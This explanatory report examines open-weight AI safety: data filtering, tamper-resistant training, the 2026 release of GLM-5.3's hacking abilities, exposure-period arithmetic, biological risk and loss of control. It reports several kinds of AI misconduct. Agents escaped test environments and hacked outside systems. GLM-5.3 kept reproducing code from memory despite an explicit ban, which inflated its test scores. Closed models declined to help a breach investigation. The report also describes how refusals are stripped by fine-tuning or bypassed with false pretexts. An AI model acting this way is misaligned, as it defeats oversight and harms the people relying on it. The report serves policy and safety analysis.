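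O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. This took 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added later. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either. An attack that manipulated the model's internal signals did raise scores on the multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the model's guessing, because the attack failed on the harder version of the questions.

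Running the attack for ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material may be harder to get than computing. The WMDP collection and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, think it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. A state laboratory could presumably assemble the material, but a lone novice probably couldn't.

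A simpler way round the filter is to give the model the missing knowledge while it works. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered and unfiltered models then both did well.

So supplying the knowledge later defeats filtering, at least when the supplied text contains the answer. But someone who can find that text could read it without a model. An attacker gets more from a model that can identify what to look for and combine what it finds. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test on large models.

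Filtering can also remove knowledge that has legitimate uses. WMDP-Bio covers viral vectors, for example, which doctors use in gene therapy, so a model without that knowledge would be less useful to some medical researchers. The models in the experiment were small, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. A larger model might learn more from whatever the filter misses.

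OpenAI's milder filtering of gpt-oss had no measurable effect. The company removed some hazardous documents and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had been trained on about twice as much biology data, and the two models scored equally well on biology tests. Half the documents may have been enough to learn the same facts. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter a great deal, but developers publish too little about what they remove for anyone to compare their methods properly.

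### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also add protection after a model's initial training. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text and is designed to leave everything else unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, but only until someone altered the model. The method also stopped the model from using dangerous information in a document it was given, which filtering could not do.

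However, the protection is fragile. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly removed it, so a company could remove it by accident while adapting a model to its own paperwork. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack these methods, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. The more durable methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

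Filtering and circuit breaking work better together, since each covers some of the other's weaknesses. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the defenses failed in every model when they combined further training with a document containing the answer. They also tried planting false facts about biological threats in the training data to make the truth harder to relearn, but this often increased the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

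Özcan and colleagues argue that it's too early to dismiss tamper resistance and that companies publishing open models should invest more in it. So far, though, it mostly protects against people who make little effort to get around it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A model trained on filtered data can't provide the removed knowledge to anyone, including virologists who need it. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for approved users, but training several versions of every model is too expensive.

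*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper alternative called GRAM. It adds extra modules to the model's network and controls which parts change as the model learns from each kind of text, so that knowledge of virology, for example, collects in one module. Removing that module leaves a model close to one that was never trained on virology. The researchers tested GRAM on invented stories and on material about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised programming. Removing a module disabled the targeted ability and preserved the others. Further training was less able to restore the ability than when the researchers had tried to erase it from an already trained model.

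In principle, a developer could publish the model without its sensitive modules and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through a hosted service. The modules would need the same protection as a closed model's weights, because a leak would permanently undo the separation. GRAM probably shares filtering's main weakness, since a model without its virology module could still read a virology paper. In July 2026, Anthropic, which developed GRAM with the company AE Studio, mentioned modular training as a possible way to make open models safer.

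### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Thinking Machines argues that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings, such as which reagent works under which conditions. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them, because they come from laboratory work. If those documents are missing from the training data, the model will probably lack the knowledge.

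Hacking depends much more on general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the code does, notice where it could go wrong and test the idea, and it needs the same abilities to repair software. A developer can remove guides to breaking into computers from the training data, but removing everything that teaches a model to reason about code would ruin it as a programming assistant. In the gpt-oss study, the model failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, so better planning and use of tools would also have made it a better hacker.

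Moonshot AI tried filtering for hacking in a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the model wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot gave these results for its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

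| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot may have missed some of the relevant material, or the model may have gained most of its hacking skill from general training in programming, as one would expect from Thinking Machines' argument.

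The published model's ordinary programming ability doesn't seem to have suffered much. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. But security staff who want to test their own systems get a slightly weaker tool. An attacker could try to restore the missing skill by training the model further or giving it accounts of known attacks to read, and the material for both is easy to find. If that worked perfectly, its score on that skill might return to about 90 per cent. For most attackers the difference is probably too small to justify the effort, especially when DeepSeek's model already scores higher than the published Kimi.

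The contrast with biology has limits too. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a capable model might work out some of what a filter removed, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a niche topic within it. A developer who wants a lasting effect may therefore have to remove much useful science.

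Filtering training data does little to prevent bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. A model can be abusive using everyday words, without the precise facts it would need to help with a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were no more consistently resistant to harmful fine-tuning than ordinary models.

### The open technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. They leave out laws, licences and other measures that aren't specific to the technology of open models.

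| Stage | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Why filtering works for some harms and not others; how to filter across languages, media and larger models; when dangerous abilities arise from harmless data |
| Training | How to erase knowledge so that it stays erased; how to plant false beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using dangerous information it looks up |
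| Testing altered models | How to build common tests; which alterations represent a realistic worst case; how to find the best attacks and defences without trying them all; how to test thousands of models |
| Partial release | Whether attackers can reconstruct the parts a developer keeps private; how to make a divided model fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption can restrict use |
| Tracing models | How to make identifying marks that survive alteration; how to work out which models descend from which; how to prove what training a model had |

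Some ways of keeping a published model safe are far from practical. For instance, a developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the only means of preparing requests for it. Existing systems of this kind can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger. Dividing a model between the user's computer and the developer's server is more feasible, but the two parts must exchange data constantly, which slows the model down. Attackers can also easily reconstruct the server's part if it is small, at least in the small models researchers have studied.

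Casper and colleagues also read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing an altered version of its model, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have done more than they documented, but Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models.

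## What happened when restricted hacking skills became freely downloadable in 2026?

By about the end of August 2026, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model with roughly the hacking ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general sale in April. Selected defenders had used the months in between to find thousands of software flaws, though it isn't clear how many they had fixed. By early October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because attackers who run a private copy of a model leave few signs of which model they used.

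### A head start for selected defenders

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura (2026) describes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Anthropic called it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw in a program, entirely without human help. The company expected other developers' models to gain the same ability, so it gave about 50 organisations early access through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

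Six weeks later Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Far fewer had been confirmed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the project had flagged 6,202 apparent flaws of that severity in more than 1,000 open-source programs, and that reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of them, or 28 per cent. Presumably some of the rest were false alarms and others were still waiting for a person to check them.

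Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair and users install it. Anthropic acknowledged that progress now depended on how quickly people could confirm, disclose and repair flaws, rather than how quickly they could find them. A large backlog is also dangerous, because a list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more members. These organisations had less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, while the original partners had nearly five. Even with 200 members, the programme covered a tiny fraction of the organisations that write or run software. But organisations outside the programme could also benefit, because when a member repairs a widely used program, the update protects everyone who installs it.

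Anthropic soon had competition. Axios reported that by 23 June OpenAI had made its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and that it outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests. The security company Aisle claimed that its AI system beat Mythos on several tests. Researchers could also find many of the same bugs without such models.

Mythos Preview was not the only way for attackers to find the flaws it found. Restricting it may still have helped, because turning a flaw into a finished exploit is a separate task and often harder than finding the flaw. Anthropic was most concerned about a model that could do both.

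Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in mid-June. Security researchers worried that it made advanced hacking much cheaper and more accessible, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But AISI found its skills comparable to those of closed models from before Mythos Preview, so nobody could yet download the ability Anthropic had restricted. In July, NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open models.

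### Hugging Face's use of an open model in its own defence

That summer, the model-sharing site Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its own systems by OpenAI's models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers had recently disclosed cases of AI agents that left their test environments and hacked outside systems.

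Hugging Face said leading American models declined to help with the investigation because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Someone investigating a break-in has to study malicious code and work out how the intruder got in, and an attacker might ask a model for help with the same things. A filter that checks only the request may not be able to tell the investigator from the attacker.

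This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can keep defenders from getting help when they most need it. It is less clear that publishing models is the remedy. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would answer its questions, and a closed provider that had vetted the company in advance could have supplied one. But vetting is harder to arrange during an emergency. A victim may also prefer not to send details of a breach off its own machines, especially to a provider whose models caused it.

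GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest closed models at the time, so the episode is stronger evidence for giving defenders a good open model than for publishing the most dangerous models. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but that isn't a reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to dismiss the problem.

The break-in was a loss of control rather than misuse, because no criminal was directing the models. It involved a company that keeps the weights of its strongest models private.

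### Z.ai's case for publishing GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it was almost as good at coding and security work as the best publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai gave trusted partners access first and released the weights about two weeks later.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to restricted access of the kind Anthropic had imposed on Mythos. The company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few closed-model companies. In a post on X, it said that an open world needs "an open shield". The argument has some force, because Anthropic selected the Glasswing members who had access to Mythos Preview and could easily have left out a volunteer who maintains an obscure but important program.

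Alongside the model, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Open-source maintainers can have their code scanned without downloading the model. Z.ai could have offered this without publishing the weights, so helping maintainers wasn't a sufficient reason to publish them. Publishing them is more useful to a company that wants to check private code on its own hardware or a team that doesn't want to depend on Z.ai.

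Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It designed these to allow bug fixing, teaching and authorised security tests. But it acknowledged before publishing the weights that it couldn't control how people would then modify or use the model. Within days of publication, several developers had posted copies with the refusals removed.

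Two weeks is long enough for partners to scan their most important code, but Glasswing's experience suggests that it isn't long enough to repair much of what they find. Z.ai's delay was short partly because Glasswing's partners had already found and repaired some flaws since April. GLM-5.3's users could no longer exploit those flaws on updated machines.

### How dangerous was the published model?

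At least four organisations tested GLM-5.3 over the following two months. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Anthropic followed on 29 September. Blanco (2026) gives Anthropic's detailed figures in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, an article for the hosting company Donweb. In late October the AI security company Irregular released results that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government-backed technology agency, published an evaluation on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

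| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Hacking ability overall | Strongest open-weight model so far | About 4 months behind the US frontier |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 50 in 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Anthropic | Full control over how a program runs, on 100 random tasks | 4% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 6%; Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2: none |
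| Irregular | 13 simulated attacks with several stages | 3 completed at least once | Irregular's best result for an open model |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Ability to develop exploits | More than double its predecessor's | |

Anthropic's Chrome test shows no real difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, since chance could easily account for six successes in 410 attempts. On the harder test of controlling a program, GLM-5.3's improvement over older models matters more than the gap between its 4 per cent and Mythos Preview's 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 never succeeded on this test, and about two months later Z.ai had nearly matched Mythos Preview.

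A 4 per cent success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker working on a private copy of a program can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance, 50 attempts would produce at least one success about 87 per cent of the time. In practice, the odds vary between programs, and some programs would probably resist every attempt. But trying can be cheap. In one of Anthropic's tests, an exploit for a publicly known flaw cost $20.40.

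Irregular's result is harder to interpret. Its scenarios drew on real incidents and required the model to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from mistakes. But completing a scenario "at least once" shows that an attack is possible, not that it is reliable, and on a live network every failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice. GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten scenarios, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trails the leading models. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

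Irregular also found a problem that affects many tests of this kind. It hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful attempts it examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to confirm a flaw it had already found. Because a model can use this memory to spot what was changed, its score may exaggerate how well it would find flaws that were in a program from the start. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the memory is in the weights. Irregular had seen the same problem in closed models.

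Memory alone can't explain the result of another of Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a popular browser that nobody had publicly described. The model combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A security expert spent less than an hour of a single day guiding it. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This was a single demonstration with an expert in charge, so it doesn't show what a novice could do.

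Irregular then explicitly banned the model from reproducing code from memory, but it repeatedly did so. This matters less to criminals than to defenders who give the model access to a live network and rely on it to stay within its instructions. Irregular advised organisations to test how well the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

How far GLM-5.3 trails the frontier depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag than CAISI's four months. CAISI's estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier at about the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Barry's would put it level with the frontier two or three months before that. On Barry's estimate, GLM-5.3 was still somewhat behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted, although the two were close at building exploits in Anthropic's own tests.

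### Testing the safeguards

Fasano and colleagues also measured how easily someone could get GLM-5.3 to help with an attack. Simple methods worked 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but none worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

The lower figure came from giving the model a false reason for wanting help, and the 100 per cent figure came from a copy with its refusals removed. Anthropic's team spent about $4,400 on computing to make that copy on its first try. The copy's refusal rate on one standard test fell from over 90 per cent to about 3 per cent, and it lost almost none of the model's ability. An outsider can't alter Claude this way without first stealing its weights, so that part of the comparison reflects the general difference between open and closed models more than any failing by Z.ai.

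The 64 per cent figure is more useful for judging Z.ai's own work, because it suggests that the trained refusals were weak even before anyone altered the model. In Irregular's tests, the official version refused none of the tasks.

Fasano and colleagues ran these safeguard tests in a simulation that didn't execute any code, as The Decoder pointed out. The percentages measure how often the model complied, not how often the resulting attack would have worked. Multiplying them by the exploit success rates wouldn't give a probability of harm, because the two tests used different tasks.

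Anthropic had a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells closed models. Its report reopened an argument between its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. Newsroom America (2026) notes that both sides have a lot of money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models. Irregular's business depends on demand for security testing, and CAISI belongs to a government that appeared to be considering rules for open models in August.

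These interests are a reason to be careful with how each tester described its results, especially Anthropic's comparison of safeguards, but they give little reason to doubt that the model was a large advance. The Japanese institute, which has a less obvious commercial interest in the dispute, also found a sharp improvement, and Z.ai itself promoted the model's hacking scores at launch.

### Why the first weeks were quiet

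On 6 October, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that GLM-5.3 had by every measure crossed the threshold people associated with Mythos, but that there was little public evidence that anything had changed. More than a month after the model's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. In April, Chmura had predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase over the following months, with a greater risk of large-scale disruption.

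Lambert's observation is evidence against the most alarming prediction, that publishing a model this capable would quickly lead to obvious disasters. If thousands of people could have caused a major outage with GLM-5.3 in its first month, somebody probably would have. The observation is much weaker evidence about slower or less visible harm.

A victim usually sees an intruder's network traffic and perhaps the malicious code, but neither reliably shows which AI model the intruder used. A closed model's developer can search its own records for signs of an attack, but when an attacker runs a private copy of GLM-5.3, only the attacker can keep such records. Lambert also pointed out that, according to public information, most AI-assisted attacks so far have involved closed models, not open ones. Attackers may prefer closed models because they can use them without renting expensive hardware. But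 the same pattern would appear if attackers used both kinds equally and only the developers of closed models could detect it.

The period was also very short. Lambert wrote less than six weeks after publication, about as long as the gang in the earlier example needed to set up its open model. An intruder may also spend weeks inside a network before anyone notices. Lambert admitted that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the true answer would take years to emerge.

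He went further and suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if someone had accidentally published Mythos. He would have expected the existing trend to speed up, with more incidents but no sudden jump. The quiet after GLM-5.3's release offers limited support for this, because Glasswing's partners had by then spent nearly five months repairing flaws. A model published in April could have been used against software that still contained all of those flaws.

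It would be just as hasty to credit Glasswing with the quiet. Attackers may have lacked the skill to use GLM-5.3 well, or found that stolen passwords and old flaws still worked. A fair test would require knowing how many of Glasswing's discoveries maintainers had fixed by the end of August, and how often GLM-5.3 finds the same flaws on its own. If maintainers had fixed most of them and GLM-5.3 finds many of the same flaws, the head start probably prevented some attacks. Glasswing would have protected people much less if GLM-5.3 mostly finds different flaws.

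### The PHP flaws and "Black October"

About two weeks after Lambert's article, people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) traces the name to a rush of critical disclosures, including PHP2Shell, which affected the programming language PHP, and flaws in the software development platform GitLab. People who used the name thought the cyber risks of AI models had started to become real.

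Publicly disclosing a flaw informs attackers as well as defenders. Publishing a fix doesn't end the danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version. The test by Ament and colleagues had already shown that an open model, GLM-5.3, could do this kind of work.

A head start in finding flaws therefore doesn't guarantee website owners much time to install fixes. Large organisations have security staff who can act at short notice, but a small business may not know that its website uses PHP.

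On 25 October, Lambert and Florian Brand asked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) whether they had been wrong about open models and cybersecurity. They also wondered why security experts discussed the recent events so differently from AI experts.

Five days later, Lambert's best guess was that work behind the scenes had sped up as more people and money went into repairing the internet. News that emergency response teams were under strain seemed to him like "the system working". He mentioned a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but cautioned that thieves have been robbing that industry for years, so incidents there are weak evidence of a new effect of AI.

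Lambert's reading is plausible, because a rise in disclosures mostly means that defenders are finding more flaws. But only a limited number of people can confirm and repair those flaws, as Anthropic had already found in May, and Lambert expected the rise to take a long time to level off. In early November, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Anyone could now download that model too, while some defenders were still working through October's flaws.

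## When would a spreading hazard pass beyond control?

A spreading hazard is beyond control while people who would do harm can obtain a capability and nobody has built adequate protection against it. Three dates determine how long that lasts. The demonstration date is when someone first shows that a model has the capability. The access date is when people who would do harm can obtain it, either by downloading a model or by getting past the safeguards on a closed one. The protection date is when defences become good enough to keep the damage bearable. If protection comes before access, the hazard stays manageable even if nobody can recall the model.

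### Counting the exposed months

Let *L* stand for the months between demonstration and access, and *D* for the months between demonstration and protection. The exposed period *E* is the difference between them, or zero if *D* is smaller than *L*:

*E* = *D* − *L*

If defences against a new hacking skill take 12 months to build, the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured leaves 5 to 8 months of exposure. A gang that gets past a closed model's safeguards on the model's first day of sale has almost no lag, so its victims are exposed for nearly the full 12 months.

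The calculation assumes that defenders start work on the demonstration date. If they start three months late, the exposure lasts three months longer. If they start six months before that date, they face at most two months of exposure, and none if the lag is six months or more. This is why Toner wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as well as delays in their spread.

A capability can also arrive without a lag. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Anyone with a copy could then use the new capability as soon as they learned the technique. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) lists such upgrades among five developments that make dangerous AI harder for regulators to see and control.

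### When protection never catches up

Exposure is permanent if no adequate defence is possible, and it can become permanent even when each defence works if new capabilities keep arriving. The table below shows a case in which a more dangerous generation of models appears every 6 months, harmful actors obtain it 5 months later, and each generation needs 12 months of defensive work. All figures are months from the start.

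| Generation | First shown | Harmful actors obtain it | Protection ready, with a separate team for each generation | Protection ready, with one team for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 18 | 24 |
| 3 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 36 |
| 4 | 18 | 23 | 30 | 48 |

With separate teams, each generation leaves people exposed for 7 months. Attackers obtain the next generation one month before that period ends, so from month 5 onwards at least one capability always lacks adequate protection. This happens whenever exposure lasts longer than the interval between generations.

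A single team falls further behind with each generation. The exposure lasts 7 months for the first, 13 for the second, 19 for the third and 25 for the fourth.

Real defenders are probably somewhere between these cases, since the same people often have to repair many programs. They also have advantages that the table leaves out. Removing a whole class of flaws from a program protects it against later models too, and defenders can use AI to shorten the work. But people who expect adaptation to succeed have to show both that each defence eventually works and that defences improve fast enough.

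### Hacking and the machines that nobody updates

A software patch doesn't protect every machine on the same date, because owners install it at different times. If 100,000 machines are vulnerable and half of those remaining are patched each month, about 3,100 are still open to attack after five months. If the owners of 10,000 machines never install the patch and the rest are patched at the same rate, about 12,800 are still open after five months, and the number never falls below 10,000.

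When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, some organisations had already protected themselves against flaws that others had not yet repaired. A longer head start would have helped the slower ones, but not organisations that never update. Those organisations need other protection, such as disconnecting old equipment from the internet or replacing it.

Many victims of hacking can recover, however. A company with good backups can restore its files, and Toner includes plans for economy-wide recovery among the defences worth building. The number of vulnerable machines is therefore a poor measure of whether hacking has passed beyond control. A long power or water outage could kill people before engineers restored service, which is far more serious than a thousand defaced websites. Toner thinks overhauling security at critical infrastructure could be extremely difficult, so this infrastructure may be the last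 part of the economy to reach its protection date.

### Biology, where defence may take years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that biology may strongly favour attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus with pandemic potential into a weapon using widely available materials. He thinks defence would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. He presented this as a concern to examine in testing before release, not as an established fact. If the lag were 6 months and the defence took 36 months, the exposure would last two and a half years.

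His argument depends on the attack being quick, but someone who downloads a model to build a biological weapon still needs materials, a place to work, practical skill and a way to spread the agent. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese researchers, Kyle Chan calls dispersal a key bottleneck, though one that AI might help to overcome. Qi Haotian argues in the same collection that AI design tools are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, cross-border access to materials and the online sharing of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions tend to omit.

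The remaining bottlenecks matter because an attack fails if any stage fails. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a novice has a 20 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is 0.16 per cent, or about 1 in 600. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 80 per cent, the overall chance is still only 0.64 per cent. If it does the same for three stages, the overall chance rises to about 10 per cent. A physical control that cuts the chance at the remaining stage from 20 per cent to 2 per cent would bring the overall chance back down to about 1 per cent. These figures are invented and real stages are not independent, but help with one stage matters much less than help with most of them.

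That makes troubleshooting an important ability. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that AI could help terrorists acquire biological agents faster by working out why experiments failed. This help would apply at every stage of laboratory work and make a second or third attempt more likely to succeed. The paper stresses that its estimates for biological terrorism are especially uncertain and that the true effect could be lower or significantly higher.

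One physical control is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA can check who the customer is and whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous organism. This check remains in place even if someone fine-tunes a downloaded model to remove its trained refusals. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, supports screening people who seek access to advanced synthesis tools. But screening fails if a supplier skips it or if the attacker owns a machine that makes DNA. O'Hanlon adds that biological laboratories are harder to police than other weapons programmes because they lack a large, distinctive physical footprint.

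The danger also depends on how much AI helps people with little training. Developers study this through uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Toner cites OpenAI's documentation for Deep Research, an AI research tool, in which the company reported that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. She concluded that the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun. In OpenAI's later worst-case test of gpt-oss, even the altered model fell below the company's High level in biology.

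Neither finding shows how many novices could finish the laboratory work, and both concern models well behind those of late 2026. A novice can get correct answers from a model and still contaminate the samples. A more convincing trial would give comparable groups of novices the same harmless laboratory tasks, let only one group use AI, and count how many people in each group finished. Researchers would have to repeat it as models improved, because a finding of no benefit would apply only to the models tested.

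Amodei's estimate of the time needed for defence fits vaccines better than it fits other measures. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She is not a biosecurity expert and offers these only as a sketch, but governments can start on all of them before anyone knows which virus to expect. If an attacker needed years of practice, defenders would also have far longer to prepare than the lag between models. Amodei's asymmetry is therefore plausible for a new pandemic virus, but it would be much weaker if screening or laboratory skill remained a serious obstacle.

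### AI systems that resist human direction

Loss of control can happen even when the person running the system means well and expects it to follow instructions. The access date is then the day someone first runs a sufficiently capable system without working controls. That could be the developer, months before the public hears of the model. The first demonstration could even be the accident itself, which would leave no buffer.

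*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" that could precede such an accident. An AI system is in this state when it has, or could acquire, enough ability and access to resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. The state may have no visible effects until a catalyst appears, which could be a malfunction or misalignment (the system pursuing aims its makers did not intend). The paper maps possible futures for highly advanced systems with broad permissions, and finds only a small minority in which the system stays safe throughout its use. That result depends on assumptions about future systems and is not a measured failure rate.

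Publishing such a system would let many more people decide what it may do. One operator might confine it to an offline computer, while another gives it a bank account and leaves it running overnight. The risk could depend more on the least careful operator than on the average one. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that training a model to behave well offers little or no defence against loss of control once its weights are open, because users can train the behaviour away. Some might do this deliberately, while others might weaken the model's obedience by accident when trying to remove annoying refusals.

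Keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent harm. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that AI agents built by Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI went rogue in 2026 and broke into hundreds of company and government systems. But a company can withdraw a faulty model that it hosts, which nobody can do once the weights are published.

Toner leaves loss of control out of her case for adaptation because societies have never had to cope with machines smarter and more capable than people. They have often coped with technologies that gave criminals more powerful tools, but she is much less confident that gradual adjustment would work for loss of control. Developers can gain a little of the missing experience from the breaches of 2026. However, those breaches involved agents that people can still outwit, so the lessons may not apply to more capable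 systems.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether some technology could be so dangerous that civilisation would not survive its spread. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

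The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are involved.
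- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few people the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough. Governments there could not fully enforce a ban on physics research, and they could never confiscate all the glass. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, and other people would do the same.

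A technology can be harder to use and still be catastrophic if each use does more harm. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people can build one small nuclear bomb after a year's work. Most cities might survive, so that world might not count as vulnerable. If such a team could instead make a disease that killed billions after a single release, only one team would have to succeed, and he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

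The effect of wide access follows from simple probability. If *N* people could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one in ten million, the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent with 10,000 people able to act, about 10 per cent with a million, and almost 100 per cent with 100 million. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the chance with 100 million people would fall to about 10 per cent. Physical bottlenecks and good defences could therefore keep even a widely held capability from causing a catastrophe, at least for a time.

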